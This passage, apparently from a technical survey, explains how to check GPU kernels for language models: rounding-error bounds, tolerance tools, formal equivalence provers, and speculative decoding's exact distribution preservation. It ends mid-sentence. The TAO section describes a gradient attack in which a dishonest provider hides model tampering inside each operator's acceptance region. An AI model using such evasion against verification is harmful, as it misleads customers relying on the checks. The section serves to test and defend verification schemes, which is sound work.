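A better tolerance has to start from the error that a correct kernel can make. Each output of a matrix product is a sum of n products, s = Σ xᵢyᵢ. Rounding a number z gives z(1 + δ), where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u, which is 2⁻²⁴ in FP32, 2⁻¹¹ in FP16 and 2⁻⁸ in BF16.

Each product goes through at most n roundings, one when the kernel multiplies and up to n − 1 as it adds. If they all push in the same direction, they change that product by a fraction of roughly nu. Adding up the changes gives the worst-case bound on the computed sum ŝ:

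|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, where γₙ = nu / (1 − nu)

This holds for any order of addition, as long as nu is below 1 and no value overflows or underflows. For n = 4,096 in FP32, nu is 2¹² × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024.

In practice some roundings go up and others go down. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and their total typically grows with the square root of n. The sum of 4,096 coin tosses scored +1 or −1, for example, could reach 4,096 but is usually within about 64 of zero. For the sum of products, √n · u is 2⁶ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁸, or about 0.0000038.

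That figure still needs a confidence factor, λ. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, uses a result by the mathematicians Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary, in which

|ŝ − s| ≤ about λ√n · u · Σ|xᵢyᵢ|

with a probability of at least about 1 − 2n · exp(−λ²/2). With n = 4,096 and λ = 6, the multiplier is 0.000023 and the probability is 99.99%. That is still about ten times tighter than the worst case.

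If a kernel kept its running total in BF16, n · u would be 16, so the worst-case bound wouldn't apply, and even √n · u would be 0.25. Kernels therefore usually add in FP32 and round to BF16 only at the end. That last rounding can change the result by up to 0.39%, which is often more than the combined error of all the FP32 additions.

Both bounds depend on Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, the total size of the products, not on the size of the answer. Suppose 4,096 products, each about 1 in size, have mixed signs and add up to 0.001. The typical error scale is 0.0000038 × 4,096, or about 0.016, which is 16 times the true answer. If the products add up to 0.000001 instead, the same error is 16,000 times the answer. Relative error therefore has no upper limit, even for a correct kernel, so no fixed rtol can cover every case. An atol large enough to cover these cases would be too loose to catch errors in small outputs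 like those of the softmax.

Cancellation also limits how large mixed-sign test inputs can be. For a sum of 4,096 terms, Du and colleagues found that scaling up mixed-sign inputs by a factor of more than 300 made a correct kernel fail KernelBench's check. Much larger inputs of a single sign didn't cause a failure, because the output and the allowed difference grew along with the error. In two KernelBench problems, the official reference fails the benchmark's own tolerance when compared with the same computation in the more precise FP64 format, with an error of up to 0.74 in one of them. The check therefore can't establish whether an FP32 kernel is correct on those problems.

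### Computing the tolerance from the calculation

Developers who run into these limits tend to loosen their tests. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries up to October 1, 2026, compared a sample of the changes with the code, and estimates that projects loosen tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tighten them. One test in Liger-Kernel, a library of kernels for training language models, has an atol of 10,000. A test in vLLM set both tolerances to 0.5 and missed a wrong memory offset that was corrupting outputs, though it also checked only a small part of the output.

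This record supports the criticism that tolerances are arbitrary, which Zhou and colleagues also make in arguing for bitwise comparison. Shi responds to this criticism with numoracle, a tool that calculates a separate tolerance for every output number on every input.

The user first defines which implementations count as correct by writing a short reference program R, understood as exact mathematics, and a precision plan Π. The plan specifies where the kernel rounds, which format it uses for each running total, and how accurate functions such as the exponential must be. It leaves open the order of additions, the division into tiles, and whether a multiplication and an addition merge into one step. An implementation is correct if it carries out the planned roundings in any permitted order. A kernel that adds extra roundings, for example by storing partial sums in BF16, does not count as correct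 unless the plan includes them.

Numoracle then runs the reference in FP64 and keeps an error estimate for each value. The estimate has to record where each error came from. Shi gives the example of multiplying 4,096 ones by a BF16 number and adding up the results. Rounding that one number causes an error of 2⁻⁹, which enters the sum 4,096 times and produces a total error of exactly 8. A model that treated the 4,096 errors as independent would allow only 1.42 and reject every correct kernel. Numoracle treats them as copies of one error and allows 17.1.

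Two checks use the result. The first requires each output to lie within its calculated bound. Because the kernel can store only certain values, the second accepts only those that a correct result could round to. Suppose the exact result before storage is 1.905. The nearest BF16 value is 1.90625, but a faulty kernel that drops the extra bits instead of rounding stores 1.8984. The general limit for one BF16 rounding at that size is about 0.0074, so the first check could accept 1.8984, but the second rejects it.

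Shi tested numoracle on 13 operators from the libraries Liger-Kernel, vLLM and Unsloth, and compared it with four kinds of fixed tolerance. One was a formula, proposed for an AMD library, that accounts for the number format and the length of the sum. Shi counted a faulty kernel as caught only if the test also passed the correct kernel on the same input.

| Test | Faulty variants caught, out of 124 | Correct Liger runs rejected | Correct Unsloth runs rejected | Correct vLLM runs rejected |
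|---|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AMD formula | 83 | 3.3% | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| Libraries' own tolerances | 77 | 4.5% | 0% | 31.2% |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 76 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| PyTorch defaults | 59 | 24.0% | 22.6% | 100% |

The row for the libraries' own tolerances covers only the formats their tests use. On inputs in those formats, numoracle caught 106. It also raised no false alarms in 30,000 runs of harmless variants, such as kernels with different block sizes.

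Many of the false alarms came from errors in the reference output. The fixed tests compare a kernel with PyTorch's output in the same low-precision format, which can be less accurate than the kernel's. For one gradient value, the FP64 answer was 0.00146491. Liger's kernel returned 0.00146484 and PyTorch's BF16 version returned 0.0018158, so the default test rejected Liger's kernel even though it was more accurate.

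Shi also tuned 400 configurations to check whether the fixed tolerances had been badly chosen. The best configuration that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of Liger inputs caught 31 of Liger's 53 faulty variants, while numoracle caught 50. A tolerance chosen after seeing every result caught 52, but it rejected 70% of correct runs when the input rows were close to zero, because normalization divides by the size of the row and magnifies every rounding error. This is good evidence that the weakness comes from using one constant for all inputs.

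The tool also detected six of seven past bugs from Liger-Kernel and Unsloth, and passed every corrected version. The seventh case was a change that added a rounding step so that Liger's kernel would match another library's. The old kernel was more accurate than the new one, and numoracle accepted both. In the mode used here, numoracle tests accuracy, so two kernels that both pass may still differ.

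Shi's method still depends on human judgment, because someone has to write the precision plan, and a plan that permits too many roundings will hide faults. The low false-alarm rate also depends on a model in which rounding errors average zero, which can fail on inputs such as tensors of identical values. A stricter mode drops that assumption but detects somewhat fewer faults. On some extreme inputs, numoracle can't calculate a finite bound and reports the result as inconclusive. The check typically takes about 83 times as long as the kernel itself, which is acceptable in a test suite but not in production. Even so, a reader can inspect and dispute a statement of which roundings are allowed more easily than a bare tolerance of 0.01.

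### Other shapes, formats and special values

Even a well-chosen tolerance won't reveal a fault if the test never runs the faulty part of the kernel. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested 24 kernels, 15 correct and 9 with faults typical of code written by language models. All nine faulty kernels passed a conventional check at a fixed shape. Sarkar then ran each kernel on 30 random inputs in each of FP32 and FP16, with shapes that included awkward sizes such as 1, 3 and 1,025, and compared the outputs with an FP64 reference, using a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and format. This test caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After Sarkar added another pair of kernels, it classified all 26 correctly on each of five GPU types.

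A faulty softmax kernel shows why the choice of input shapes matters in testing. GPU kernels often process a row in blocks of fixed length and fill any unused places with a padding value. For softmax the padding should be −∞, because exp(−∞) is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel used 0, so each unused place added exp(0) = 1. For a row of three zeros padded to a length of four, it would return 1/4 for each entry instead of 1/3. The kernel is correct when the row fills its block exactly, because there is no padding. It failed 13 of 30 random cases, but none of the 10 that used only regular shapes.

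Other faults in the collection are less informative. One kernel left out a factor of 0.5, which doubles every output. A check can pass this kernel only if the tolerance is larger than the correct outputs, so a pass reflects the chosen tolerance more than the use of a single shape. Sarkar wrote all the faults, basing them on mistakes documented in other work, so the study shows that a conventional check can miss such faults but not how often models make them.

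The perfect score on correct kernels may not hold in other settings either. Du and colleagues reconstructed a similar random test from the paper's description, with input sizes spanning six powers of ten, and applied KernelBench's tolerances. Their test rejected correct kernels 107 times.

A companion paper, *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026), sets each tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the errors that correct kernels had produced. According to Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, this raised the share of faulty cases detected from 73.2% to 82.4% but also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct ones. When Shi tried the same rule on the three libraries, it rejected between 31% and 41% of later correct runs. Tolerances learned from one set of inputs seem to transfer poorly to another.

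Shah and Shrestha also examined kernels that models had actually written. They took 2,638 from a public collection whose own pipeline had accepted them. The collection has no separate label for correctness, so they treated a recorded speedup as the sign of acceptance. Their verifier has twelve checks, ten of which applied to these kernels. Where a check needs a tolerance, it comes from the square-root rule:

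atol ≈ 4ε√N × the scale of the output

Here N is the length of the sum and ε is the gap between 1 and the next representable number. For N = 4,096 in FP32, the multiplier is about 0.00003. Other checks need no tolerance.

| What a correct kernel must do | Kernels that failed, where the check applied |
|---|---|
| Return NaN ("not a number") and infinities wherever the reference does | 34.2% |
| Give correct values on varied inputs, including very large and very small ones | 23.6% |
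| Work at other shapes | 18.1% |
| Keep an FP32 running total when the inputs are FP16 | 13.8% |
| Return the same bytes in five repeated runs | 4.9% |

Of the kernels tested, 62.1% failed at least one check, and 39.5% had a failure that would count as one at any tolerance. Of those 1,043 kernels, 868 failed the check in which the verifier deliberately puts NaN and infinities into the input. Without that check the figure falls to 8.7%, so 39.5% shouldn't be read as the share of kernels that give wrong outputs on ordinary inputs. A kernel that turns NaN into an ordinary number still changes behavior, and in training it can hide the first sign that a run has broken down.

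KernelBench's original check accepted 1,487 of the kernels that the verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 of the disputed cases by hand and classed 16 as plainly broken, 8 as dependent on the tolerance and 7 as outside the scope of the audit. Of the 213 kernels in a second collection, written in NVIDIA's CUDA language, 20.2% failed a check unrelated to precision. Most of those failed at new shapes, and only one gave wrong values on varied inputs. How much a conventional check misses therefore depends heavily on the collection and on which behaviors a replacement must preserve.

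### Checking one operator at a time

The tests so far compare single kernels, but a language model runs thousands of operations in sequence. A worst-case error bound carried through all of them would soon be too loose to reject any result. *TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) avoids this by checking each operator separately.

TAO is for customers who pay someone else to run an open model and want to know that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper one. The customer can't insist on identical bits, because the provider may use a different GPU. TAO instead gives each operator an acceptance region. For a given input, it calculates the operator's output ŷ and a bound τ for each element, and accepts any value between ŷ − τ and ŷ + τ.

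For softmax, TAO follows the error through each step:

1. Subtracting the maximum m from an input x causes a rounding error of at most about u(|x| + |m|).
2. Taking the exponential turns that absolute error into a relative error of about the same size, and adds up to 2u of its own.
3. Adding up the exponentials carries their errors into the sum and adds more, using either the worst-case or the square-root bound.
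4. Dividing each exponential by the sum combines the errors of both and adds one more rounding.

The result is a bound for each output probability. TAO has similar rules for 35 other common operators. Its square-root bounds use λ = 4, which Yao and colleagues equate with 99.93% confidence.

If a challenger reruns the model and gets a result that differs too much from the provider's, the two parties split the list of operators into parts and find the first part where they disagree. They repeat this until they reach a single operator whose inputs they agree on. With two parts per split, this took 11 to 13 rounds for the four models tested. A calculation then checks whether the provider's output for that operator lies within the theoretical bound.

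If an output falls within the theoretical error bounds, a committee can apply a stricter test, with thresholds based on measured differences. To set these thresholds, the researchers ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU, recorded how much each operator's outputs varied, and multiplied the variation by three. For the transformers tested, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

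Yao and colleagues then acted as a dishonest provider, using gradients to search for small changes to many operators that together would change the model's prediction while each stayed inside its acceptance region. Success rates varied with how far the target answer initially trailed the original prediction. With worst-case bounds, the attack succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts on the text classifier BERT-large and up to 12.6% on Qwen3-8B. With square-root bounds, it never succeeded on BERT-large and succeeded in at most 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B. With the measured thresholds, it never succeeded on either model.

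That last result doesn't cover near-ties. The researchers picked target tokens at random from broad groups, and even in the easiest group the target typically trailed the model's top choice by about 18 logits. With the measured thresholds at their tightest setting, failed attacks still narrowed this gap by about 0.8 logits on average. A change that size would be enough to replace the top token wherever the runner-up was close behind.

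### Close numbers and different choices

Ordinary rounding can also change the top token, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' BF16 runs. If each logit can change by up to ε, the top token is certain to stay on top only if it leads by more than 2ε. Suppose the reference's top two BF16 logits are 20 and 19.625, making the first token about 1.45 times as likely as the second. If a new kernel returns 19.75 and 19.875 instead, greedy decoding picks the second token, but the kernel still passes PyTorch's default test because each logit is off by 0.25 and the test allows more than 0.31.

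Differences in the logits also affect sampling. A change of at most ε in every logit can multiply a token's probability by as much as exp(2ε), or about 1.65 for ε = 0.25, because the numerator of the softmax can rise while the denominator falls.

Image models can have the same problem. Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, compared image models on different processors and found an object detector whose outputs agreed to within 0.00001 but whose final detections differed. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, ranks them by score and discards the lower-ranked duplicates. The tiny differences in output changed the ranking and therefore which boxes were kept. Sorting the boxes by score and then by position made the detections consistent, although the outputs still differed slightly.

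A passing tolerance test therefore shows only that the outputs were close on the inputs, shapes and formats tested. Later choices based on those outputs may still differ, and small differences may grow over many training updates. A team that cares about greedy output can record the gap between the top two logits at each position. If the preceding text is the same and each logit differs by at most ε, the chosen token can't change where the gap exceeds 2ε. At the remaining positions, the team has to compare the chosen tokens directly.

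## Proofs that two programs are equal in exact arithmetic

A wrong formula can give answers close enough to pass a tolerance test. FlagGems, a library of kernels for language models, had a kernel that recovered a variance v from a stored value r = 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant. The correct formula is 1/r² − ε, but the kernel computed 1/r² + ε, so its answer was too large by 2ε. With ε = 0.00001, the error is 0.00002, which can easily pass as rounding error in a test. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) reports finding this bug by comparing formulas instead of numbers.

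Comparing two programs' formulas tests whether the programs are equal in exact arithmetic, which is what "mathematically the same" means. A proof of this equality covers every input and needs no tolerance.

### One softmax, two programs

The textbook softmax reads its inputs twice, first to add up their exponentials and then to divide each exponential by the total. Subtracting the maximum to prevent overflow takes another pass. Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, showed how to find the maximum and the total in a single pass. Their program keeps a running maximum m, which starts at −∞, and a running total d, which starts at 0. For each new input x it computes

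m′ = max(m, x)

d′ = d · exp(m − m′) + exp(x − m′)

A final pass returns exp(xᵢ − m) / d for each input.

To see why this works, suppose d is the sum of exp(xᵢ − m) over the inputs read so far. Multiplying it by exp(m − m′) turns each term into exp(xᵢ − m′), because exp(a) · exp(b) = exp(a + b). Adding exp(x − m′) then includes the new input, so d′ is the correct total for the new maximum. After the last input, each output is

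exp(xᵢ − m) / Σₖ exp(xₖ − m) = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ)

because the factor exp(−m) cancels. The two programs are equal in exact arithmetic.

They still round differently. Here are both on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, with every result rounded to four significant digits:

| Step | Textbook version | Online version |
|---|---|---|
| Total after reading 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total after reading 1 | 1 + 2.718 = 3.718 | 1 × 0.3679 + 1 = 1.368 |
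| Total after reading 2 | 3.718 + 7.389 = 11.11 | 1.368 × 0.3679 + 1 = 1.503 |
| Output for the input 2 | 7.389 / 11.11 = 0.6651 | 1 / 1.503 = 0.6653 |

The correct output is 0.6652. The two versions first round differently at the second input, where the maximum rises from 0 to 1. The textbook version rounds e to 2.718, while the online version rounds 1/e to 0.3679 and uses it to rescale its total. The next rescaling carries that rounding error forward.

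### From two kernels to two formulas

Volta, the tool built by Driscoll and colleagues, automates this kind of argument for GPU kernels:

1. It reads both kernels in PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents for its GPUs. The tensor sizes and the number of threads must be fixed in advance.
2. It replaces each input number with a symbol and runs the kernel on the symbols. An addition instruction then produces a formula such as x₀ + x₁ instead of a number.
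3. When the kernel finishes, each output holds a formula. With four inputs, the first output of the textbook softmax is exp(x₀) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃)).
4. It rewrites the formulas from both kernels in a standard form and checks that they match.

Threads on a GPU can run in many orders, but Volta tries only one. In the textbook kernel, each of four threads stores one exponential in shared memory, waits at a barrier for the others, and then reads all four. Without the barrier, a thread could read a slot before another thread had filled it, which is a data race. Volta tracks which threads use each slot between barriers and rejects the kernel if it finds a race. If it finds no race and the threads don't get stuck waiting for each other, a theorem guarantees that every other order produces the same formulas. The researchers checked the theorem's proof by computer.

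For the final comparison, Volta subtracts one formula from the other and multiplies out the fractions. This typically leaves a sum of the form

p₁ · exp(h₁) + p₂ · exp(h₂) + …

where each p and h is a polynomial in the inputs. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if the exponents differ by more than a constant, the sum is zero for all inputs only when every p is zero. Roughly, the fastest-growing exponential eventually outgrows the rest, so the other terms can't cancel it. The theorem doesn't cover an exponential inside another exponential, as when one softmax feeds into another, and there Volta may fail to recognize equal formulas.

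Volta supports addition, multiplication, division, exponentials, maxima, minima and the GPU's special instructions for matrix products. It doesn't support square roots, which normalization layers use, or kernels whose branches or memory addresses depend on the data, such as those that sort values. It compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the other blocks behave the same way, so it can't compare two kernels that divide the output among blocks differently. It also doesn't support asynchronous copying. A newer project, *SentryWard* (2026), targets warp-specialized kernels, in which different groups of threads do different jobs.

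Within these limits, Volta proved three FlashAttention kernels equal to a plain attention kernel in under three minutes each. Z3, a general-purpose solver, couldn't decide these cases even when given the rule for multiplying exponentials. Volta also verified a convolution kernel, written by a language model, that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. In an NVIDIA tutorial on fast summation, it proved the first four kernels equal and rejected the last three for data races. Those three relied on groups of 32 threads running in step, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

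### Random tests without rounding

*Mirage* (2024) describes a program that searches for faster versions of a tensor computation and has to check many candidates against the original. It runs both on random inputs in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers wrap around at a prime p. This arithmetic needs no rounding, so programs with the same formula always agree exactly. Programs with different formulas can also agree by chance on some inputs. Modulo 7, for example, x² equals x when x is 0 or 1, but not for the other five values.

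Exponentials need a second prime, q, that divides p − 1. Mirage computes exponents modulo q and replaces exp(x) with ωˣ modulo p, where ω is a number for which ω^q = 1 modulo p. This preserves the rule exp(a) · exp(b) = exp(a + b). For example, with p = 7 and q = 3, ω can be 2, because 2³ = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. Then exp(1) · exp(2) becomes 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. The sum 1 + 2 is 0 modulo 3, so exp(1 + 2) becomes 2⁰, which is also 1.

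Equal programs always pass, but an unequal pair can pass by chance. Reducing that chance to any chosen δ requires a number of tests proportional to k · ln(1/δ), where k is the number of exponential terms. *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates* (2025) proves a related bound that requires primes large enough for the number of terms and the size of the coefficients.

The theory covers sums, products, division and at most one exponential on any path from input to output. It doesn't cover the maximum in the online softmax. Mirage chooses data layouts, the order of operations and memory allocation after the check, so the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in those steps.

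### One output for every input

In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) check a few outputs for every input, whereas an ordinary test checks every output for a few inputs. They expect that a bug triggered only by rare inputs will affect many output locations when it appears.

One AI-written kernel in their study should have added 64 numbers but stopped its loop too early and added only 32. The next step applied GELU, an activation function that returns almost zero for very negative inputs. On KernelBench's random inputs, the full and half sums were both so negative that GELU returned nearly the same result for each. In a simulation of 400,000 output locations, the largest difference was 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01. The researchers' tool, Dirigo, traces one output location back to every input that can affect it. It then uses the solver Z3 to search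 for input values that make the two programs' formulas for that output differ. Z3 either finds such values or proves that none exist.

Dirigo checked 6,988 AI-written programs that had passed KernelBench's test and found bugs in 600 of them. Of these, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example through data races, and 226 computed something different from the reference. The researchers confirmed each of the 226 differences by running the original programs on an input that exposed it. The programs include many near-duplicates, and the 600 buggy programs come from 68 of the benchmark's 100 tasks.

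Dirigo found 218 of the 226 wrong computations at the first location it checked. This supports the hypothesis, but the sample includes only bugs that Dirigo found, and Dirigo is more likely to miss bugs confined to a few locations. It found one bug only after checking 1,289 locations. Checking every location avoids this problem, and Dirigo did this for 1,646 programs. For some others, a full check would take up to an estimated seven years.

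Vu and Tan built Racer to find bugs in production kernels. It compares the full outputs of two programs, so the programs may divide the work among blocks differently or consist of several kernels run in sequence. It returns a proof that the programs are equal, an input on which they differ, or "unknown". For example, in a vLLM kernel that rotates pairs of numbers, one output was c·x₀ − s·x₂, while the reference had c·x₀ − s·x₁. These differ by s(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 when s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. To save time, Racer proves that one output matches in both programs and reuses the proof for other outputs whose formulas differ only in the names of the inputs.

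| Result | Dirigo, 6,988 AI-written programs | Racer, 2,408 production kernels |
|---|---|---|
| No difference found | 3,341, with at least five output locations proved | 1,698, with a proof for at least one configuration |
| Bug or possible bug | 600 bugs | 197 to investigate |
| Ran out of time | 1,175 | 14 |
| Not supported | 1,872 | 499 |

The Racer study found 82 distinct bugs in 23 libraries, and 76 of the bugs were new. Developers or independent contributors confirmed 41 of the new ones. Six of the 82 were wrong formulas whose errors were within the tolerance, like the one in FlagGems. Seven appeared only for particular input values. One kernel, for example, should have set every input from −0.5 to 0.5 to zero, including the endpoints, but left 0.5 unchanged. Another 11 depended on conditions that tests had held fixed, such as the initial value of an output cell that the kernel added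 to without first setting it to zero.

The researchers estimate that a tolerance test would catch only 47 of the 82 bugs even if it tried every possible input. Volta caught 9, and in 41 cases it stopped at an instruction it didn't support. The set contains only bugs from the Racer study, so the comparison can't measure how many Racer misses.

### Proving determinism instead

Volta, Dirigo and Racer compare different programs and ignore rounding. The Vosti proofs by Qin and colleagues include rounding but compare an engine only with itself, showing that a request gets the same bits however the engine batches, schedules and caches.

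The kernel proof compares two runs of one kernel, such as a run with a single token and a run with that token in a large batch. It matches the operations that affect the token and shows that both runs apply them in the same order to the same values. The results are therefore bitwise identical, because the same operation rounds the same values in the same way, so the proof needs no model of rounding. An attention kernel may also process blocks of later text, which must not affect the token's result. The proof shows that processing these blocks leaves the token's intermediate results unchanged, bit for bit.

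The engine proof is mainly about the KV cache. Qin and colleagues prove that, at every step, each stored entry has the same bits it would have if the engine had computed it from scratch for the same preceding tokens, even as the engine shares, deletes and recomputes entries. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for 14,000 lines of engine code. In tests on seven models, the logits matched bit for bit in all 5,488 comparisons.

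The guarantee assumes that the values entering attention are finite, which the engine doesn't check while it runs. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but processed prompts more slowly.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof of equality in exact arithmetic doesn't bound rounding error. Volta treats a conversion from FP32 to FP16 as no change, so a kernel that wrongly stores its running total in FP16 has the same formula as a correct one. Catching that fault requires a rounding-error bound like those described in the previous section. Exact arithmetic also has no overflow, so Volta proves the textbook and online softmax equal even though large inputs make only the textbook version overflow.

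Compilers replace functions such as the logarithm with approximate arithmetic. Dirigo and Racer recognize this code and treat it as the exact function. Dirigo also treats two slightly different formulas for GELU as equal by default, so some of its proofs establish slightly less than equality in exact arithmetic.

NVIDIA's software still has to translate PTX into machine code after the check, so a bug in that step could change the result. A proof also can't detect a faulty chip, like those that silently corrupted data at ByteDance.

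The reference can also be wrong, and a proof, like a bitwise match, would not reveal the mistake. This matters in practice for Racer because a language model drafted some of its references. The check can also miss a bug because of the tensor sizes, which the person running it chooses. The softmax kernel with the wrong padding value, described in the previous section, would pass at any size that fills its blocks exactly.

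Some researchers apply formal proof to rounded numbers. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) uses reasoning about floating-point values to compare generated kernels with formal specifications. Kernels that reorder their sums would often fail a check for floating-point equality. For these kernels, a team can prove that the formulas match and separately bound the rounding error.

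## Speculative decoding and exact preservation of the output distribution

When a language model samples text at random, two runs of the same program usually produce different outputs. A change to the sampling method should therefore be judged by distributional equality rather than identical output. Speculative decoding provably meets this standard.

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation from large models. Each new token normally takes a full forward pass, and most of that time goes into moving the weights through memory, so a pass that reads a few extra tokens takes about as long. A faster draft model can therefore guess the next few tokens, and the target model can check all the guesses in one pass. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that took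 14.1 milliseconds per token, using a draft model that took 1.8 milliseconds. With four guesses per pass, the average time per token fell to 7.5 milliseconds for summaries and 5.7 for code.

### One round of the algorithm

Let p(x) be the target model's probability for the next token x, and q(x) the draft model's. One round works as follows:

1. The draft model samples a token from q, appends it to the text, and repeats this until it has proposed γ tokens.
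2. The target model reads the text and all the proposals in one pass, which gives p for each proposed position and for the position after the last one.
3. Going from left to right, the algorithm accepts each proposal x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that proposal and all later ones. It then draws a replacement from r, the positive part of p − q rescaled to sum to 1: r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p(y) − q(y)).
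5. If it accepts every proposal, it draws one bonus token from p at the last position.

A round therefore adds between 1 and γ + 1 tokens. After a rejection, the algorithm must discard the later proposals because both models computed the probabilities for those proposals from a text that contained the rejected token.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3).

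| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Draft probability q | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chance of accepting this proposal | 1 | 0.6 | 0.667 | |
| Probability of proposing and accepting it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Probability added by replacement | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Output probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

The draft model proposes B and C too often, so the algorithm rejects the excess probability, which is 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. It reassigns the total of 0.3 to A, the only token that the draft model proposes too rarely, and the output probabilities then equal p exactly.

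Drawing the replacement from p would give the wrong distribution, (0.35, 0.39, 0.26), because B and C would get back part of the excess. Leviathan and colleagues note that replacements from p do work if the algorithm divides p(x)/q(x) by its largest value, 2.5 here. It would then accept only 40% of proposals instead of 70%.

### Why the output follows p

The algorithm can output a token x in two ways. The probability that the draft model proposes x and the algorithm accepts it is

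q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Adding this up over all tokens gives the total chance of acceptance, so the chance of rejection is

1 − Σ min(p(y), q(y)) = Σ max(0, p(y) − q(y))

This is also the denominator of r(x). Multiplying the chance of rejection by r(x) cancels it and leaves max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The total probability of x is therefore

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

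The proof holds for any draft distribution q, so a poor draft model slows generation but doesn't change the output distribution. Leviathan and colleagues tried drafting with a table that predicts each token from the previous one alone. When they used it to draft translations for an 11-billion-parameter model, about 20% of its predictions were accepted, enough for an estimated 1.25-fold speedup.

The chance of rejection is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, called the total variation distance:

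TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The probability of rejecting a proposal equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of tokens. In the example it is 0.3, since the set "B or C" has probability 0.5 under p and 0.8 under q. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, prove that no other choice of acceptance probabilities and replacement distribution can preserve p and reject less often. If a round has γ proposals, each with the same independent chance α of acceptance, it adds (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens on average. With α = 0.7 and three proposals, that is 2.53.

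Yin and colleagues extend the proof to whole texts by induction. Suppose the first t tokens have the right joint distribution. Whatever those tokens are, the next one follows p for that text, either by the one-token proof or because it is a bonus token drawn from p directly. So

P(x₁, …, xₜ₊₁) = P(x₁, …, xₜ) · p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

which is the same product as in ordinary sampling. The end of a text is also a token, so the distribution of lengths stays the same too.

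The guarantee covers only the complete output. In the example, accepted proposals alone have probabilities of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which would make B look like the model's most probable token. A team that collects samples for training has to keep the replacement and bonus tokens too.

### The same distribution but different text

The theorem guarantees the same output distribution, but speculative decoding and ordinary sampling can still produce different text from the same random seed. Suppose a seed produces the numbers 0.6 and 0.9. Ordinary sampling can assign the numbers below 0.5 to A, those from 0.5 to 0.8 to B and the rest to C, so 0.6 selects B. Speculative decoding uses 0.6 to choose the draft model's proposal. Under q, B covers the numbers from 0.2 to 0.7, so the proposal is also B. The second number, 0.9, is above B's acceptance probability of 0.6, so the algorithm rejects B and returns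 A. If the draft model were perfect (q = p), the same two numbers would have produced B.

Upgrading the draft model in standard speculative decoding can change every sampled output even though the distribution stays the same. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) show this in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* by asking a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model whether NP-hard problems can be approximated efficiently. The standard algorithm gave a different answer in each of three setups: no draft model, a 9-billion-parameter draft model and a 2-billion-parameter one. Such changes make results harder to reproduce and debug.

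Under greedy decoding, preserving the target model's output distribution is equivalent to producing the same tokens, because the model always selects its top token. Speculative decoding accepts a proposed token if it is the target model's top token and otherwise replaces it with that token.

### Making the sample independent of the draft model

In exact-match verification, the algorithm samples a token from the target model's distribution p at each position after the target model's pass. It keeps the draft model's proposals until one differs from the sample at its position, then outputs that sample instead. Every output token is therefore a sample from p. If the program also fixes the random numbers for each position in advance, changing the draft model can't change the text.

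The drawback is a lower acceptance rate. If the two models draw tokens independently, they agree with probability Σ p(x)q(x), which is 0.31 in the example. Even a draft model with the same distribution as the target would reach only 0.38, whereas the standard rule would accept all its proposals.

*Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (Timor, Mamou et al., 2025) uses exact matching when the draft and target models divide text into tokens differently. If the draft model proposes "aa" as one token and the target model's vocabulary contains only "a", the standard rule has to reject the proposal. The paper's algorithm converts the proposal to text and compares it as two tokens. This algorithm is the default for such pairs of models in the widely used Hugging Face Transformers library.

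The models can agree far more often if they share random numbers. A coupling is a way of drawing two samples together so that each follows its own distribution, and a good one makes them agree often. Daliri and colleagues draw one random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token i. The target model picks the token with the smallest value of

−ln(uᵢ) / pᵢ

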